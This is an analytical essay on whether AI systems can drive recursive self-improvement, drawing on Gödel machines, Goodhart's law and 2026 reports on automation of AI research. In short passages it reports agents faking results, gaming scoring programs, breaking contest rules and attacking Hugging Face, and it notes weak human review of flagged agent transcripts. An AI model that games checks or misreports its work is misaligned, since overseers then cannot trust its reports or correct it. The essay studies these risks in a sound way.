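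Yudkowsky expects an explosion. His main evidence is that human ancestors became much more intelligent without each improvement taking evolution ten times as long as the one before. This evidence is suggestive at best, since those ancestors weren't designing one another. He also expects the largest gains to come from better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later examined whether software progress alone could sustain the loop.

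Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as the ability to steer the future, efficiently and in many different domains, towards outcomes that rank high in some "preference ordering". The ordering can come from anywhere. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, steered games towards positions that its programmers had defined as wins. By this definition, a machine could be vastly more intelligent than people while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

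Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion could start with a machine far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since a machine could be excellent at computer science but poor at, say, charming people. His example of a machine that is not capable enough is the optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. It can process its own code to produce a faster compiler. Processing the code again gains nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations and cannot search for kinds its programmers left out.

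The upper end is a machine with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between the two ends. He admits that AI may be no use at improving AI for a long time, until it can do computer science about as well as people, and that human scientists would have to make the improvements until then. This is close to Roitblat's view of the present, except that Yudkowsky expects this period to end.

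### A machine that rewrites itself for one fixed goal

If people had to supply a new problem for every improvement, a machine with only one human-given goal would soon get stuck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a machine that would avoid this. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

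The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, and may be quite bad at it. The other searches for proofs. The designer also gives the machine a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its starting software and whatever the designer knows about its surroundings. Finally, the axioms include a utility function, u, which expresses the goal. A typical choice is

u = the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life

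The proof searcher produces pairs, each made up of a new program and an attempted proof about it. It is looking for a proof of one kind of statement:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the old program and go on searching)

When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding something better later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now beats waiting, which prevents the machine from settling for a small improvement when it should wait for a big one. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

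The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. So it can't award itself imaginary rewards. The designer's goal governs every later version, and people don't have to state a new one.

That one goal can give the machine many problems to solve. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years faces a hard task and proves that it will collect more reward if it spends ten years building faster computers, which nobody asked it to do. In another, it works out that experimenting on its surroundings would increase its reward. In principle, the only limits are what a computer can calculate and what the machine can prove from its axioms.

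So people don't have to keep formulating problems in order for a machine to keep revising itself. But the design doesn't show that an explosion would happen, because Schmidhuber proved only that any change the machine makes is a good one, not that it will find many such changes or find them soon.

In practice, a Gödel machine would probably find very few improvements that it could prove worthwhile. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. A more ordinary difficulty is that most improvements in AI depend on facts about the world. Researchers can't prove that a new mix of training data will make a language model better at chemistry, so they train the model and test it. A Gödel machine could run the same experiment, but it would still need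 axioms strong enough to turn the result into a proof about its expected reward.

The search is also too slow to be practical. Schmidhuber's starting method tries out short programs that write proofs, giving shorter ones more time. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 20 instructions long. That program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the search time, so if it needs a millionth of a second to run, the search takes around three million years. The machine could speed up its search, but only after it finds a proof.

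Schmidhuber argued in one of the 2012 commentaries that Gödel machines were well on the way to an explosion. Chalmers replied that he was "given pause" by how far their implementation lagged behind the theory.

Schmidhuber had earlier built learners that worked without proofs. They changed themselves, checked from time to time whether reward was coming in faster than before, and undid the changes that had not helped. This is much closer to what AI developers do, but it lacks the guarantee that proofs provide, because measurements can be misleading.

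### Final goals and derived problems

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and takes on a derived problem because solving it would help with something else. The Gödel machine's final goal is to maximise u, and building faster computers is a derived problem.

Self-improvement can also be a derived problem for an AI system. Yudkowsky points out that almost any final goal gives a system a reason to become more capable, whether the goal is a flourishing galactic civilisation or a supply of 200-metre-tall cheesecakes. A developer would not have to rely on this, since they could give the system the goal "improve AI" directly.

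When critics say that AI can't set its own problems, they may mean that it can't choose final goals or that it can't derive problems from them. An intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to choose final goals, but it does require somebody to keep deriving problems from those goals, which is most of what a research laboratory does.

Here is an invented example. A company tells an AI agent to make the next model better at research.

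The agent first needs a way to tell whether a model is good at research. It collects 200 published experiments that tested a change to a training method. The model has to rerun each experiment and determine whether the change helped. The current model gets 80 right.

Next, the agent reads the records of the 120 failures. In 40 of them the model's code crashed. In 30 it used up its computing budget on the wrong experiment. In the other 50 everything ran properly, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from the results.

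The agent looks at those 50 more closely. In a typical case, the original method reached a loss of 2.31 and the changed method reached 2.29, so the model reported that the change had helped. But two runs of the same method from different random starting points can differ by 0.03, so the model had mistaken random variation for an improvement.

Now the agent can write a well-specified task. It makes 10,000 pairs of training runs. In half of the pairs the two methods are identical, and in the other half one is better. The new model has to classify each pair as one kind or the other, and can request more runs before it answers. The target is 95% accuracy on pairs it has not seen in training.

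The company supplied one vague sentence. The agent noticed a problem, decided it was worth fixing because it caused the most failures, and stated it so that a program could search for a solution and recognise one. This is problem formulation by the definition used here, at levels 3 and 4 of the earlier table. The company kept level 5, since it chose to use its computers for this rather than something else.

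Roitblat could object that this is an easy case, because statisticians have long understood chance variation. The agent only had to recognise a familiar fault, as Simon's architect recognises that a house needs heating. A fault that nobody has named would be harder to find. This objection fairly limits what the example shows, but a good deal of progress could still come from familiar faults. Whether that would be enough for an explosion depends on how quickly those faults run out.

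### The reply from evolution

Evolution has no foresight and cannot formulate problems, yet it produced people, who can. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that only something that formulates problems can produce something else that does. Chalmers argues that if a blind process could do this, people, who can think ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

This argument works well against the claim that no mechanical process could ever lead to a machine that poses problems, but it is weaker against Roitblat, who does not make that claim.

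One weakness is the cost. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that evolution went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it reached humans. It also spreads its improvements slowly. A mutation that raises an organism's fitness by a fraction s takes about

2 × ln(population) / s

generations to spread to everyone. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that comes to 875 generations, and the mutation has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all. Yudkowsky draws the encouraging conclusion that engineers should easily beat such a clumsy process. But no developer could afford to imitate it, so they would have to find a shortcut, and the critics' point is that people find the shortcuts.

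Humans may also have evolved intelligence by luck. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did, so the process looks easier than it was. Yudkowsky compares this to people who each have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however much the locks differed in difficulty. He argues that the stretch from early hominids to humans was too short to contain a very unlikely step. Earlier stages may well have contained such steps. Because of the problem of luck, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role in his 2012 reply.

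Evolution was not an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky notes that after *Homo erectus* evolved, its intelligence did not guide the next mutations. So evolution shows that a process can create problem-setters without formulating any problems, but not that such a process can speed itself up.

Finally, AI developers have to devise measures of success and keep making the tasks harder, whereas evolution needed no one to do either. Natural selection directly favours organisms that leave more descendants, so no one had to write a score to stand in for success. Rivals, predators and parasites also kept making it harder to leave descendants.

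### Measures that wear out

Only the part of the objection about measurement still holds. A self-improving system has to tell better versions of itself from worse ones. The Gödel machine does this by proof, and natural selection does it through which organisms live and which die. Developers who want a model that is better at research can do neither, so they use a proxy, which is something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. The 200 experiments in the example are a proxy. Proxies stop working when a system improves against them for long enough, so somebody has to keep devising new ones. That means deciding what counts as success, which is problem formulation.

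A proxy can stop being useful because the models become too good for it. Suppose that after several generations the model gets 196 of the 200 experiments right, and the next model gets 198. A model at this level will often score two higher or lower by chance on a different set of 200 experiments, so nobody can tell whether the new one is better. The test can no longer measure improvement, even if the models still have a great deal to learn about research.

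A model can also score higher on a proxy without getting better at what the proxy was meant to measure. Journals prefer positive results, so suppose that the change helped in 160 of the 200 published experiments. A model that always answers "yes, it helped" then scores 160, twice the original score, without running any experiments. Training that rewards the score will push models towards this trick. The general problem, which economists call Goodhart's law after Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

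Proof would not help if the goal were a proxy. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine might delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher. If u were the score on the 200 experiments, always answering "yes" would be a good policy by that measure, and the machine would look for a proof of this.

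Chalmers's argument has the same weakness, because it starts by assuming a measure of intelligence. He concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as the logarithm, so he requires a measure that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. That is a good defence of the result's importance, but it doesn't help a developer whose models have learned to raise the measure without improving what people care about.

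One way around the problem is to use measures that stay useful for much longer. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however clever the prover, and timing two correct programs always shows which is faster. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its test got harder as it improved. AI research has some measures like these, such as the amount of compute it takes to train a model to a given loss on new text. A system could make a great deal of progress on them before anyone had to write another test. But they cover only part of what makes a good researcher, and a faster training program does not help much with choosing what to study.

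The "somebody" who devises new measures could also be a machine. In the example, the agent wrote both the first test and the later one about luck, and models already help to design evaluations. But something still has to judge whether the new test is any good. One could check whether models that do well on it later make discoveries that hold up. That is a much better measure than any test, but it is slow, and even the fastest-improving system would have to wait for the results.

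If people have to do this work, its effect on the acceleration depends on how often they have to do it. In the series from the first section, equal amounts of progress take 12 months, then 6, then 3. Suppose each round of progress uses up one set of tests, and people need 6 months to write the next set and can't start until they have seen the new model. Then no round can take less than 6 months, and the acceleration stops after the first halving, however fast the machines do everything else. If a set of tests lasted ten rounds instead, people would delay only one round in ten, and most of the acceleration could happen between those delays.

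## Which parts of AI research do people still do?

How much people would slow a self-improving system depends on which jobs they keep. Outsiders mostly had to guess who did what inside the companies that build the strongest models until September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on the division of labour in their own research. Both drew on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

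### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) takes its name from a US database that economists use to track automation. The database splits about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but the tasks are too broad to be much use here. One task, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

Epoch's own list has more than sixty narrower tasks, grouped into six phases. The right-hand column below applies the phases to the invented example from the last section, in which a model kept mistaking random variation for an improvement.

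| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Fix this fault before the crashes |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Plan to train the model on pairs of runs |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the program that makes the 10,000 pairs |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Train the new model, and restart it if a machine fails |
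| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside research | Check whether it gets 95% of new pairs right |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Tell the other teams |

Problem formulation falls mostly under "decide", but part of it comes earlier, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can decide to fix it. In the example, the fault was noticed while the agent was analysing old results.

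Epoch also rates how far AI has taken over each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale and writes the ratings as AL0 to AL5.

| Rating | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI looks things up or polishes text now and then |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews it all |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces, and a person directs it closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces up |
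| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

These ratings describe who does a task, while the five levels of research work in the first section describe what sort of task it is. For example, an AI system could reach AL4 at retraining a spam filter while people still made every decision about what the filter is for.

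Epoch's researchers call their ratings "quite subjective". They also point out that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems that can pass results to one another directly may never need to write a summary memo, so being bad at it wouldn't matter.

### Agents at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people had worked.

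The figure measures running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, and comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Those hours are spread over many agents at once, including agents that other agents launched. An hour that an agent wastes on a bad idea counts as much as any other, so the figure does not mean that each researcher gained three colleagues. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher uses a little over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while someone at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth.

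OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch's phases, counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January and kept growing, and agents also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote.

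That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. A one-page plan might take 700 tokens and the program that carries it out 70,000, so planning would make up only 1% of an agent's output even if the agent did all of it. There is better evidence that people still do the planning, because OpenAI says directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, for example, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

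People also step in while agents are working. Over the six months to July, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. How much this matters depends on whether they were formulating the problem, for example by telling an agent that its experiment tests the wrong thing, or giving minor help, such as telling it which folder to look in.

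OpenAI describes its system as an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is work at levels 1 and 2, as defined earlier.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses the question more directly by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate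 Claude model assigned the rating.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. More than 90% was at "collaborates" (AL3) or higher, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI does large pieces but a person still makes the decisions.

Claude models were rating Claude's own contribution, and the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is easy to get wrong because it depends on how closely a person directed the work. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the judge wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 is about 19%. Such errors don't explain the rise since February as easily. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the judge would also have promoted a tenth of February's AL3 tasks. February's measured AL4 share was less than 1%, so AL3 tasks would have had to make up under a tenth of the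 work at that time.

A percentage of tasks also depends on how the tasks are divided. Roitblat's list of 17 human contributions has only one line for choosing problems, and an index can likewise give this work too little weight if it has dozens of categories for code and only a few for deciding what the code should do. Epoch tried to avoid this by dividing tasks that need research taste into finer categories. Anthropic's index may also miss decisions that people make in conversation, because it samples written records.

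Both companies have reasons to want high numbers. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an article about how more capable models let customers take on more work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and a high figure supports his case. These incentives don't show that the numbers are wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone else check them.

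Anthropic will publish the measures regularly and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers can see METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it.

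### Who writes the code, and who reads it

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

So seven of every eight lines are ones an engineer in 2024 would not have got round to writing. Their value is much less clear. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. That guess was about weaker models than today's, but the reasoning applies to any count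 of lines.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to compare AI's contributions with human effort. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude didn't save anyone four years. It did something useful that the company had not thought worth an engineer's time. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research lean towards successes, and that it is hard to judge the size of those contributions relative to human effort.

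People disagree about how much a given gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity boost about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, which it takes to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times faster, and guesses that 5 times would be enough.

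People who no longer write the code largely try to keep up with what AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This ratio covers the whole company, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 3.1. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing. The company now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise.

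AI has also taken over some of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Human review is still a bottleneck. Elsewhere, people have largely stopped checking. IT之家 reports that software that looks for dangerous behaviour by agents flags around 100,000 transcripts a week at Anthropic, and that people review about 50 of them.

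### Choosing the goals

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that in both engineering and research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but "large performance gaps persist" when it has to choose goals. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, though the company's study of how well models choose the next step in a research session suggests that the gap is narrowing.

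Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model again as the judge. "Open-ended" here means that the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, so the increase doesn't necessarily show progress on choosing goals. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude worked out how to proceed without being told, but recognizing that the crashes were a problem didn't require good judgment.

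Epoch has tested AI models on its staff's regular work, including planning research projects and graphic design. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. Epoch does not build frontier models, so these results are only indirect evidence about the laboratories that do, but it also was not grading its own product.

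The decisions people still make may take little time but matter a great deal. Suppose a laboratory has 50 proposals for improving its next model, 5 of which would work, and enough compute to test 10. If it picks 10 at random, it can expect to find one that works. If someone with good taste picks the 10 and finds 4, the laboratory gets four times as many improvements from the same compute. Reading the proposals might take that person a day, while the experiments take thousands of agent-hours, so the choice would hardly show up in a count of hours, tokens or lines of code.

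Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. New designs as important as the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at this. The answer is convincing for failures like the crashing jobs, which anybody can see, but less so for the earlier step of choosing what to scale up. A laboratory that can build and test everything faster still has to decide which of its 50 proposals deserves a months-long training run.

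## How far can AI improve AI when people supply the goal and the score?

Most of the well-documented cases of AI improving AI follow the same loop. People write a program that scores solutions, and provide a first solution, which can be poor. An AI system then repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to one of the best solutions so far.
2. Run the changed version.
3. Score it.
4. Keep the change if it helped, and otherwise drop it.

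Bhavsar, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares ten such methods and finds that they differ in what the system may change, what does the scoring, and whether the search has fixed limits. These methods are level 2 work because people have already decided what counts as success.

### Three working loops

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that applies the loop to a population of programs. Language models write altered versions of some of the better programs, and the highest-scoring programs are used to start the next round. Users describe the problem in ordinary language and supply a simple first program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve. They usually supply the evaluator too, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

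AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. That operation became 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the total. AI therefore sped up the development of its own successor, but only slightly. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%.

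DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. In separate work on matrix multiplication, it found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for this case, from 1969. AlphaEvolve did this by rewriting much of a search program, including its loss function, a choice the engineer in the spam filter example had to make. People only had to provide a test of whether the resulting method multiplied matrices correctly and how many multiplications it used.

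DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference probably lies in the problems. One of DeepMind's was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one without overlaps, so the score is just the number of spheres. When the score is less obvious, finding it can be most of the work.

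The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and a program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits that program, including its own editing tools. People supplied the benchmark, a simple first version of the agent, and the language model, which stayed the same throughout. In the benchmark, SWE-bench, an agent gets a real piece of software and a bug report and has to write a fix that passes the software's tests. The agent gave itself better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a step for reviewing its own work. Bhavsar reports that its score rose from 20% to 50%.

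The system also keeps an archive of earlier versions and can go back to one that isn't the current best. Suppose a new editing tool makes the agent worse until the agent also gets instructions on how to use it. A system that keeps only the top scorer would discard the tool after one test.

This is a small example of the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument, since an agent that codes better is also better at rewriting its own code. But the agent's underlying model never improved, and better tools can improve an agent's performance only up to a point if the model stays the same. People also kept the final checking outside the agent's control, which was wise because the agent sometimes faked its results.

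The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a much simpler loop. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), people supply two files. One prepares the training data and does the scoring, and the agent may not edit it. The other contains instructions in plain English. The agent edits a third file, which holds a small language model and its training method. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, and the score measures how well the model predicts unseen text.

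Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. The changes also worked on a larger model, where together they cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists some of the faults the agent fixed. A multiplier was missing, so the model's attention was spread too thinly. One component had no regularization, a standard protection against fitting the training data too closely. Karpathy had missed these faults while carefully tuning the code by hand, but he did not call the fixes groundbreaking research.

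An agent whose ideas work 3% of the time is only useful if tests are quick. 700 experiments take about 58 hours at five minutes each, but would take nearly two years at a day each. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that short tests can favor a change that helps in the first five minutes but hurts later. The gain on the larger model suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

In the same discussion, Karpathy wrote that without more specific instructions the agent mostly does something like adjusting settings. For a second round he told it to look for ideas in another project. This produced new components for the network as well as more tuning, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Kahn adds that the agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so its successor would not be any better at research and the loop did not feed back into itself.

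### What a 52-fold speed-up means

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task before release. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

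The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and the human figure covers at most a day's work, so these numbers do not mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person or that it makes AI research 52 times faster. The comparison between models is much more informative because the task stayed the same for those eleven months.

People can also achieve very large speed-ups if they have enough time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

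With help from Claude, METR also sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newer software library, together gave a 21-fold speed-up. Speed-ups multiply, so deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. This supports Anthropic's argument that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas.

But the contest probably undervalues deep ideas. One such idea was Muon, a new way of updating a network's parameters, which developers have since used in large models such as Kimi K2. Many of the shallow tricks may help only a small model on particular chips. METR cites research that found the biggest gains in efficiency come from ideas that become more valuable as models grow, and a contest with small models can't measure that increase in value.

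AI agents share credit with people for four of the 77 records. None of the four ideas was deep, although one agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR warns against concluding much from four cases, especially because recent human records look similar.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a larger test. For two weeks the company let two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, compete in a version of the contest where entrants may change only the update method and related settings. Entrants are scored on how few training steps they need. After about 10,000 runs, Claude reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

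The agents made this 2% improvement largely by combining methods that people had published, some of them during the experiment. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or fixated on one method. In a separate run, the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

Roitblat could reasonably cite this result, because the agents had a clear goal, a clear score and a great deal of compute, and they still could not produce a new method that worked. But the experiment has no human comparison. Contest records include only the ideas that succeeded, so nobody knows how many original ideas the human entrants tried before one helped. Prime Intellect describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

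### An open research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a project closer to ordinary research. It studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which was the first section's example of level 4 work. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, turned this question into a number. A small model labels training examples, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The score is the share of the gap that the student closes:

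gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Their work took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

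The contest favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they had 112 hours between them, a seventh of what the agents had. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they could tailor their answers to the test, and they found several ways to game it that nobody had predicted.

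Some of the agents' methods were still quite inventive. One checks whether examples the strong model treats as similar have the same label, combines this with three other signals, and trains only on the more trustworthy half of the data. It recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues describe this method as "alien", though they found most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple.

People supplied the problem, the scoring rubric and a broad research direction for each agent. When they left out the directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But in earlier trials, agents did worse when people gave more detailed guidance, such as fixing the order of their work or committing them to a list of specific ideas.

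The agents' methods did not all work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new datasets in mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. That method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment; they did not try the one that had recovered 97%. The team suspects that its way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude. The result shows that a method that works on small models may not work on large ones, but a single attempt can't show how often such methods transfer.

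### What the mathematical proofs needed

Mathematics tests the claim about problem spaces that people supply better than contests do, because a program can check a proof and an open problem has no published answer to copy.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, then

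determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of products, and each product takes one number from every row and column. The only difference is that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. A 20 by 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the proofs show that none exists. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

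People had defined the permanent, posed the question and explained why it was important. But a proof of a hard theorem also needs lemmas, smaller statements that somebody has to think of before anyone can prove them. OpenAI's record of an earlier result on the permanent shows how an AI system came up with some lemmas.

Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, picked out that earlier result as the one that excited him most among several AI proofs. It shows that calculating the permanent of an n by n table takes at least on the order of

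n² × log log n

operations. This is a much weaker statement than VP ≠ VNP. Just using every number in the table once takes about n² operations, and with natural logarithms the extra factor is still below 3 when n is a million.

Even so, the proof changed direction several times. OpenAI's walkthrough describes an argument about "Newton volumes" that failed. The successful argument used a "critical cone", which concentrates much of the complexity at one point, and a way of packing many small blocks into a single permanent. The question mentions none of these ideas, so the model had to introduce them and solve the smaller problems they created, even if specialists already knew the concepts from other work.

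This is the same kind of step as colouring the mutilated chessboard. In both cases, someone else asked the question and the solver found a representation that made it answerable.

The rules of logic fix the space of possible proofs in advance, so a critic could reply that the machine was still searching a given space. The same is true of human mathematicians. There are also 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill 10,000 characters using 100 symbols, and knowing that a proof is somewhere among them doesn't help anyone find it. If "given space" covers this case, the claim no longer distinguishes machines from people. If it means a space that makes the solution easy to look for, as the chess tree does, the proofs are evidence against the claim.

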